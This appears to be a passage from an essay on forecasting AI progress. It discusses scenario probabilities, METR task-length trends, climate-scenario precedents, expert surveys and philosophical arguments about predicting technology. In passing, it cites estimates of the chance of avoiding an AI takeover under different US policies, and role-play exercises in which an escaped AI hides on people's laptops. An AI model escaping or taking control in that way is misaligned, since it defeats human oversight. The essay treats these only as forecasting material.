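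A scenario that does not come true may still have been plausible when it was written. AI progress up to 2030 cannot both stall and accelerate, so most of the scenarios in the OECD's set were always going to fail. Claims of plausibility could be tested only across many scenarios, and only if teams said what they meant by "plausible". If they meant a chance of at least 5%, for example, about five or more of every hundred broad futures they called plausible should happen.

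### The stall that did not happen

One of the OECD's scenarios has already failed. Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario illustrative numbers, including the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best AI systems of mid-2030 would complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured 137 minutes when the OECD team stopped collecting information in October 2025, and the team projected that figure forward in four ways.

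| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more and then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Progress continues | It doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month |

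According to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenarios. That is three times the length the stall scenario gave for mid-2030, and well ahead of the scenario in which progress continues. At one doubling every seven months, the figure would have taken about 17 months to rise from 137 minutes to 12 hours, but it reached 12 hours about four months after the OECD's cutoff.

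The measure covers only software tasks, and a system that succeeds half of the time is not reliable. The Government Office for Science warns that the measure does not show equal autonomy in other kinds of work, so physical or social skills could have improved much less. But the stall scenario described capabilities staying roughly the same in every area, including software, which it used as one of its measures of progress, and AI systems still losing track during longer tasks. The scenario could now come true as written only if companies lost or withdrew systems they have already built.

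Progress could still stop at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A government would have to prepare differently for that future, because it would have to live permanently with systems that can do more than a day's programming by themselves. The plateau described by Özcan and colleagues has also fared badly. In their story, progress had flattened by late 2026, but during 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of advanced AI to earlier dates.

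On the possibilist reading, the OECD team were right to call the stall plausible, because nothing known in October 2025 ruled it out. Someone who takes "plausible" to mean "reasonably likely" had grounds to object even then. The scenario allowed only one more doubling, which the team calculated would take about six months at the current pace, so a trend that had held for years would have had to break almost at once. The fact that the stall did not happen strengthens this objection only a little. If one official had given the stall a 25% chance and another 2%, they would have given the actual outcome chances of 75% and 98%, which favours the second official's estimate by only about 1.3 to one.

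The disclaimer holds insofar as the team never claimed that progress would stall and so made no forecasting error. But they also advised governments to consider the full range of trajectories when developing policies, and that advice is useful only if the range stays roughly right while officials are using it. By the summer of 2026, a ministry that divided its planning equally among the four scenarios would have been devoting a quarter of its effort to a future that was already practically impossible.

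The Government Office for Science avoided this problem in June 2026 by starting its capability scale above the AI systems of the day. It describes the ends of the scale as the limits of what is plausible by 2030, not as absolute limits. Its choice of which futures were plausible enough to include still amounts to a prediction that AI in 2030 will be substantially more capable than AI in mid-2026. That prediction looks safe, but if progress had stopped that June and never resumed, none of the five scenarios would have described the result.

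## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

In 2001 climate scientists argued in the journal *Nature* about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The IPCC had recently published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and had declined to say which were more likely. Combined with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, the scenarios implied warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius.

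The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that governments could not decide how to respond without knowing how likely the dangerous outcomes were, and that they would make up their own probabilities if experts did not provide them. Some researchers were already treating the IPCC's 40 emissions scenarios as equally likely, which the IPCC had not intended. Probabilities assigned this way depend on how the IPCC grouped and counted its scenarios, rather than on any judgement about how the world might develop. The IPCC sorted the scenarios into four families, and 17 of the 40 belonged to the A1 family. Weighting every scenario equally therefore gives A1 a 43% chance, while weighting every family equally gives it 25%.

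Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Natural scientists estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. Grubler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for science. Another reason for caution is that some uncertainty comes from things the modellers left out because they did not know about them. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* calls this kind "non-quantifiable and irreducible".

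Webster and colleagues (2002) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nonetheless tried to supply probabilities. They developed emissions scenarios "with known probability characteristics" from projections of human activity over the next hundred years. But such probabilities are right only if the economic model and its input ranges are right, so they cannot account for anything the modellers left out.

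### How the worst case became "business as usual"

For the major assessment it completed in 2014, the IPCC replaced these scenarios with four new pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. Its designers placed it near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy and gave it no probability. Over the following years, many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were the default outcome.

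In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this practice in *Nature*. RCP8.5 leads to nearly five degrees of warming by 2100, while they thought existing policies would lead to about three. It also assumes that coal use will grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, so it was still useful for planning until mid-century.

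Climate modellers have since designed a new set of scenarios for the next IPCC assessment, whose highest pathway is lower than the old one. In the design paper, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues call the old top level implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. This is a judgement about likelihood, although they express it in terms of plausibility.

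This history supports Schneider on one point. RCP8.5 was published without a probability, and many readers came to assume that it was the most likely outcome. A probability might not have been accurate, however. Around 2010 China's coal use was rising fast and few people expected solar power to become as cheap as it did, so experts might well have given RCP8.5 too high a probability. Even so, a figure of 20% would have been hard to reconcile with the phrase "business as usual".

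### Who gives numbers for AI

The teams behind the main sets of AI scenarios have mostly sided with Grubler and Nakicenovic. The OECD says likelihoods are difficult to assign, and the Government Office for Science put them outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

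The think tank did publish some evidence about likelihood, however. It estimated how AI systems in each scenario would score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. For the take-off scenario, the fastest of the five, it estimated a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025. This matched the median forecast on Metaculus, as the think tank mentions in an appendix. A minister who saw the five scenarios side by side would probably have taken the fastest for an outlier, even though on this one measure it began at the level forecasters expected.

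The AI 2040 team give probabilities even though their main scenario is a recommendation. Besides Plan A, the verified slowdown they favour, they describe several other ways the United States might respond to advanced AI. The figures below come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's guide to the scenario. The middle column gives the range across five of the authors. The last column gives estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, of the chance that people avoid a takeover by AI systems with their own goals if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029.

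| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if attempted |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company slows down a little | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five consider Plan D the most likely. 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a higher range for Plan A, 5–20%. The difference may come from wording, since that range covers Plan A "or something like it", a broader group of futures that must be at least as likely as Plan A alone. The AI Futures Project called Plan A "plausible enough to aim for" when it announced the scenario, so readers can see roughly what probability "plausible"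 meant in this case.

The two columns are easy to mix up. Hamamoto first reported 42% as the team's estimated chance of success, then corrected this. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A, and he and his co-authors think it probably won't.

### How a share of votes became a probability

A similar confusion affected the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Every month the institute asks for forecasts about AI from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public.

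An early survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI can review research literature at the level of a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Under "rapid progress", it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. "Moderate progress" lies in between.

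The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had taken place. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. But when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first reported the results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

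Two readers objected on an online forum that the report had dropped the words "best match", and that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. The institute accepted the point about "best match" at once. It defended calling the numbers probabilities at first, but had changed the wording by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

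The two quantities can differ a lot. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and is sure that the whole panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and that nobody will if it doesn't. She expects an average vote share of 23%. Another expert gives it only a 10% chance, but he expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and one in six to choose it if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 16.7%, which is also 23%. Their identical answers hide the fact that she thinks rapid progress is more than twice as likely as he does.

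The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The first expert expects either everyone or nobody to vote for "rapid". The institute penalises the square of her error, so she should answer 23%. If it penalised the absolute size of the error instead, she should answer zero, because she thinks the share will probably be zero. It seems unlikely that many panelists worked this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

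The institute asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it a resolution criterion for scoring the forecasts. The question also makes a stubborn expert consider what colleagues will conclude. One critic suggested asking panelists for both their own probability and the vote they expect, which would have kept these advantages and shown how far the two numbers differ. The researchers also pointed out that this was one question among 18 and that their main findings were based on several pieces of evidence.

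### What the number is a probability of

Restoring the words "best match" changes the meaning too. When people must choose one of three scenarios, the slow one also covers every future in which AI progresses even less. One of the critics thought that AI had less than a one in a thousand chance of doing everything in the slow scenario by the end of 2030, partly because the scenario included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached that level. The critic could still sensibly expect many votes for "slow", because it would be the closest option to a world with little progress. So could those panelists, if they expected little further progress.

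"The probability of a scenario" can mean the chance that everything important in the story happens, that the future falls within stated limits, that the story fits the future better than the others in its set, or that a particular group of people will say it fits best. The third kind of probability always adds up to 100% across the set, even if every story fits badly. One person can give the same scenario four very different probabilities, one for each meaning, without contradiction.

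The probability may also depend on what governments do. Lifland's 72% is conditional on the United States attempting Plan A, whereas the 3–15% is the chance that Plan A happens. An American president deciding whether to attempt Plan A needs to know what would follow from each choice, and has little use for someone else's estimate that presidents probably won't attempt it. A ministry in Tokyo that has to prepare for whatever the United States does also needs the 3–15% estimate. Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection to putting probabilities on social choices is therefore convincing when the reader is the one choosing, but weaker when other people are, because diplomats and central bankers routinely estimate what others will do.

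### The argument from budgets

The main argument for probabilities is that no ministry can prepare for every future, so ministries must set priorities. Sensible priorities depend on how bad each future would be, how much preparation would help, and how likely that future is. If scenario writers omit likelihoods, officials will rely on their own guesses. If the writers know more about AI than the officials do, they should share their estimates.

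Setting priorities usually requires at least rough probabilities. A policy that works tolerably well in every scenario needs none, but few policies cost nothing in the futures where nobody needs them. For other policies, it may be enough to know that the chance of a disaster is high enough to justify the cost of prevention, but judging that still takes a rough estimate.

It is more doubtful that the people who write a scenario are the best judges of its probability. Someone can be good at working out how an arms race might unfold and poor at judging how likely it is. A scenario team could ask experienced forecasters for the probabilities instead. In a 2026 survey, economists assigned probabilities to scenarios of AI progress, which shows that people outside the scenario teams are willing to do this.

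Such probabilities become more useful when combined with conditional forecasts. Suppose economists expect unemployment of 4% if AI progress is slow, 6% if it is moderate and 15% if it is rapid, and give the three scenarios chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. Their overall forecast is 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.2%. A finance ministry could use that figure for its budget and still keep a plan for 15%. Without the probabilities, it would have to choose one of the three unemployment figures or average them, and a plain average would give 8.3%.

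### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity should have no influence on policy. They argue that a forecaster could justify such an estimate from past cases, from theory or from a proven record of good judgement, and that none of these is available.

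Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of drivers. AI has never driven a species to extinction, so a forecaster has to use some other class of events for comparison. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible classes and looked in each for the rate of human extinction or of something resembling AI capturing humanity's resources. He noted that interpreting and combining these classes required several decisions about the data. Careful forecasters could make those decisions differently and get very different estimates.

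Simulations do not supply the missing probabilities. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100 role-playing exercises about advanced AI. Around four ended in much the same way, with most data centres shut down by international agreement, a secret national project still running, and an escaped AI hiding on people's laptops. This does not mean that the outcome has a 4% chance of happening, because the players know each other's theories about AI, and whoever plays the AI systems decides whether those systems' goals match what people intended, which is one of the main things anyone would want to find out.

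Forecasts can sometimes rest on theory instead of past cases. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate whether it will hit the Earth, although they have seen few impacts. No accepted theory of how advanced AI systems will behave allows a similar calculation.

That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose that certain disasters each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and a forecaster gives each one 1%, which is a hundred times too high. On average, this error worsens her Brier score by only about 0.0001 per question. If 1% were correct, 300 such questions would still pass without a disaster about 5% of the time, so even a run that long would not prove her wrong. Extinction forecasts can never be checked against a series of results.

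People's estimates also look unstable. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. In another of the institute's projects, people worried about AI and sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

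Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of probability estimates that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Their argument is convincing for extinction, but most of it does not apply to scenarios for 2030. Forecasters can extend measured trends a few years ahead, answer dozens of related questions and soon find out how accurate they were. Experts can disagree widely on these questions too. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts' uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter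 said at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less. Such wide disagreement is a reason to publish the range of answers alongside the median, but a minister can still learn from the forecasts that few experts thought the event nearly impossible.

Probabilities can also help compare plans even when the exact numbers are unreliable. Lifland said that he was "very much not confident" in his exact estimates for the AI 2040 plans but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than the alternatives involving a race. According to Hamamoto, the authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover ranged from 70% to 81% under Plan A and from 10% to 55% under Plan D. The lowest estimate for Plan A is above the highest for Plan D, so the authors all rank Plan A higher despite disagreeing about the numbers. But they work closely together and share many assumptions, and someone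 who doubts that China would keep to an agreement might rank the plans differently.

Declining to give a number does not remove the problem either. A government that does nothing about a risk is acting as if the risk were small or action were useless, and it has no better evidence for that than others have for a probability of 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a policy may be justified whatever the probability, for instance because it also protects against ordinary accidents. That reply works for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it does not help much with a measure as demanding as a halt to AI development, which hardly anyone would support without thinking the danger reasonably likely.

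### Probabilities for signposts

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasting. Planners would write contrasting scenarios without probabilities, then identify signposts, events that would show early on which scenario the world was moving towards. Forecasters would estimate the probabilities of a cluster of these events and update them as news arrived. This would keep the forecasts focused on questions that matter and tie the scenarios to evidence.

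A probability might have helped officials using the OECD's stall scenario, in which METR's measure of task length reaches only four hours by mid-2030. In October 2025 the OECD could have asked forecasters whether the figure would pass four hours by mid-2026. If they had given a high probability, officials would have had warning that the scenario was likely to fail within months, and the result would have confirmed it in time for them to change their plans.

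Assigning probabilities only to signposts can still imply probabilities for scenarios. Suppose an official considers only two possibilities, fast and slow progress, and thinks a signpost has a 90% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Forecasters give the signpost a 40% chance overall. If p is the chance of fast progress, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4, so the implied value of p is about 29%, even if no one publishes it. That probability should rise to 64% if the signpost appears and fall to 5% if it does not.

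The result depends heavily on how much more likely the signpost is under one scenario than the other. If it has a 30% chance of appearing under slow progress instead of 20%, the implied chance of fast progress drops from 29% to 17%. Forecasters can build a track record of predicting whether signposts appear, but they still have to judge how strongly each signpost favours one scenario. Using several signposts helps if they do not all depend on the same trend.

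Signposts can also disappear. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that METR had "basically stopped putting out scores" on task length because AI systems had become too good for its tests. A forecaster with an unresolved forecast of those scores would have needed another measure just as progress became most interesting.

And some disagreements have few early signs that could help settle them. In the eight-week project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the worried and sceptical participants to find questions, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. Even the best question would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups, because they disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI became very capable. A government can use signposts to tell whether it is in the OECD's slow or fast scenario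 by 2030, but it can learn much less from them about how the fast one ends.

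## Arguments that transformative technology cannot be predicted

A technology is transformative if it changes society about as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. Some philosophers and social scientists think nobody could predict such a technology, however good the data or careful the forecaster. They argue from the nature of discovery, the lack of similar past cases, or the kind of uncertainty involved. Most were not writing about AI, but if they are right, their conclusions apply to every AI scenario.

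### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper opposed what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can work out its next stages. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism. Popper summarised his case in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through it step by step. Its core is:

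1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected the population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

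The first premise is hard to deny, but new knowledge does not influence everything equally. A government can predict fairly well how many 40-year-olds will live in its country in 2060, because they have already been born. Popper accepted this limit to his argument. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his remark that he had refuted predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence history. He also allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a tax cut would do. But AI progress consists largely of new knowledge, so this limit doesn't exempt AI forecasts from the argument.

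Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge then. Popper admitted that this argument was not a proof. He later offered one, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. He inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

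But a person can predict that researchers will learn enough for a certain purpose without knowing what they will learn. The head of a laboratory, for example, may have good grounds to predict that within five years her chemists will have a battery that lasts twice as long, even though she cannot say today what they will discover.

### MacIntyre on inventing the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that within ten years a person will invent the wheel. A companion asks what a wheel is. The predictor explains about the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The argument can be set out like this:

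1. To predict an invention, one must say what it is.
2. To say what a radically new invention is, is to invent it.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict a radically new invention.

The first premise is false if predicting an invention only requires describing what it does. The Stone Age predictor could have said that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that then took ten people. The invention of the wheel would have made this prediction true even if he had no concept of a wheel, and so would the taming of an ox.

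The second premise fits the wheel unusually well, because a person who understands a wheel can more or less make one. But physicists could describe a fusion power station decades before anyone could build one. MacIntyre limits his claim to inventions that consist essentially of a radically new concept. He says that a flying machine was not radically new, since people already had the concepts of a bird and a machine and only had to combine them. By the same standard, an AI system that does the work of a human researcher is not radically new. MacIntyre's argument therefore does not rule out predicting that such systems will arrive, but it applies much better to any new concepts they then produce.

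MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. He says that to predict which unproved statements in some field mathematicians would prove within ten years, a computer would need a procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones. In the 1930s, the logician Alonzo Church showed that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to include arithmetic. However, Church ruled out only a method that always gives the right answer for every statement. A method that works for some statements, or that gives probabilities and is sometimes wrong, remains possible. The LEAP experts did not need a general procedure to forecast whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

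MacIntyre finds three other sources of unpredictability: people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, rivals try to mislead one another, and trivial accidents can have large effects. He mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start where the battle will take place, how long it will last and which units will fight, whereas Lee did not even know that he was about to fight it. Role-playing exercises about AI have the same weakness, because the organisers decide in advance who the players are and what the crisis is about. According to the North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, an introduction to the book, MacIntyre still accepts that people can predict a good deal, and thinks they could not live well otherwise.

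### Predicting results from trends

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the pace to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, had 80 billion in 2022. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years. Engineers had to invent many things along the way, including a method of printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Moore did not have to foresee any of them. (Chipmakers also treated his prediction as a target, which helped it come true.)

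Such predictions can work partly because progress seldom depends on one person's idea. Kelly (2010) lists inventions that several people made independently. The thermometer had six inventors, and Joseph Henry, Samuel Morse, William Cooke, Charles Wheatstone and Karl Steinheil all worked out the electric telegraph. Without Morse, someone else would have produced a telegraph at about the same time. However, a list of successful inventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out everything that many people looked for and nobody found.

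Popper objected to relying on trends because a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because little disturbs the solar system and the planets repeat their movements, but modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper was right, so a forecaster who extends a trend should say which conditions have to continue (for AI, mainly spending on chips, electricity and researchers) and allow for the chance that they won't. But his argument doesn't show that such forecasts are worthless, and he himself did not deny that observing trends could be useful in practice.

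A trend can support a prediction that AI will reach some level but leave the date very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's measure of software task length was about five hours in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this measure doubled every 197 days over the whole period measured, but every 131 days since 2023. A forecaster has to choose between these rates, and the choice matters more the further ahead the target is.

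| Target | Doublings needed from 5 hours | Time needed at the slower rate | Time needed at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (about a month of work) | 5 | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 2,000 hours (about a year of work) | 8.6 | 4.7 years | 3.1 years |

The two rates imply dates 11 months apart for the nearer target and 19 months apart for the further one. Neither rate is guaranteed to last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

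The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around METR's 12-hour figure for early 2026 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks hard enough to challenge the latest model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible changes to METR's method moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that one kind of error could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. At the rates above, an error of that size moves every predicted date by five to eight months, however distant the date, whereas an error in the growth rate moves later dates by more.

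Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take a person may also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which is reassuring for anyone extending the trend, but nobody can check whether this continues for tasks longer than those in the test.

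Even a perfect forecast of the length of tasks AI can complete would not show what form the technology will take. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Someone who knew only that the trend on software tasks would continue could not have predicted whether AI would be excellent at programming but poor at judgement, or closer to having all the skills of a researcher.

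The social effects are even harder to predict. Two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios assume the same path of AI capability, with AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, many new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks, many lose their work and most of the profits go abroad. A minister could not tell from trends in AI test scores which to expect. The wheel is an earlier example. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know they never built carts, probably in part because they had no large animals to pull them.

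### Novelty and base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases, such as the accident rate among drivers of a given age. The argument from novelty is that forecasters of transformative technology have nowhere to start:

1. A well-founded probability needs a base rate from a class of similar past cases.
2. A transformative technology is too new to belong to any such class.
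3. Therefore, nobody can give it a well-founded probability.

The first premise is too strong as a general rule, because a good theory can replace a base rate. Without such a theory of AI, however, the premise is close to true in this case.

The second premise is more doubtful. Every event is new in some respects and familiar in others. Each football match is a new event, yet bookmakers can set odds on it. AI is harder to forecast because it belongs to several classes, each of which resembles it in a different way. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will transform the economy within ten years has to choose among them.

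She could count past transformations. Farming and industry make two in about 10,000 years, or one every 500 decades.

She could instead treat AI as a research goal that scientists have pursued without complete success since 1956, the year a summer workshop at Dartmouth College named the field. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is m/(n + m + 1). If each year counts as a try, 70 failures give a chance of 10/81 for the next ten years. But the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which seems absurd for so ambitious a goal. If she assumes a first-year chance of one in a thousand instead, the result falls to 10/1,079.

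A forecaster could also compare AI with other general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Perhaps four of these (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory) brought about the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

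| Class | Chance for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic transformations | 0.2% in ten years | Treats the present like any other decade since the Stone Age |
| Research goals, by Laplace's rule | 12% in ten years | Success in research need not transform the economy |
| Research goals, with a sceptical start | 0.9% in ten years | The starting figure is a guess |
| General-purpose technologies | 17%, with no time limit | Depends on who compiles the list |

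The ten-year figures differ by a factor of 60. None of them reflects what AI can already do, so the forecaster should treat them only as starting points. Suppose she thinks today's AI systems are 20 times more likely to exist if a transformation is less than ten years away than if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises 0.2% to about 4% and 12% to about 73%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about today's AI and still reach very different probabilities because they started from different reference classes.

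Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take the argument from novelty further. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI escapes human control and found many bold claims with little support. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is too strong for predictions with a date, since a prediction that AI will take over by 2030 will be false if it has not happened by then. But they are right that nobody can prove or disprove such a prediction today. They recommend examining the conditions on which these futures depend, such as infrastructure and the power of large companies.

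Examining a scenario's conditions also helps with the missing base rate. There has never been an AI takeover, but there have been many power stations, chip factories, export bans and arms control treaties, and a forecaster can find out how long they took and how often they failed. She can then estimate parts of the scenario from these past cases, and would mainly have to guess how the parts interact. For events in the next year or two, such as the next model's test scores, the previous few years of AI progress are a good reference class.

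### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't work out his odds from past cases, because his situation is too unusual to group with others.

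Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined deep uncertainty in more detail in a 2003 RAND report, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the main forces interact, what probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the possible outcomes. Disagreement about value could remain even if people agreed completely about what AI would do.

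Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A probability means something only if it rests on a known mechanism or on a record of similar cases.
2. The long-term effects of AI have neither.
3. Collecting more data now will not supply them.
4. Therefore, probabilities for these effects mean nothing.

The Government Office for Science's view that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty is close to the third premise. This is true of nearly every forecast, including tomorrow's weather, if "resolve" means remove completely, but the office's own work is evidence against it if "resolve" means reduce. The office replaced its 2023 scenarios because the facts had changed. As recently as March 2024, METR's task length had been only about four minutes. The office now says that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030 and expects a few large companies to keep dominating the market. More data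 clearly narrowed its view of AI's abilities but did much less to show whether people would keep their jobs.

The first premise faces a more basic objection. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently argued that a probability is a person's degree of belief, revealed by how the person would act. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes and he would spend at most 12 minutes going to ask. If p is his degree of belief that he has the right road, then 12 = (1 − p) × 60, so p is 80%. He has no record of similar crossroads and may never have thought of a number, but he acts as if he were 80% sure.

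Ramsey and de Finetti also showed why such beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Suppose an official gives a 60% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2035 and a 60% chance that it won't. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost her $1.20 and return exactly one dollar whatever happened. On this view, anyone can give a probability to anything clearly defined, including the effects of AI in 2060, and logic alone can show only whether those probabilities are consistent with each other.

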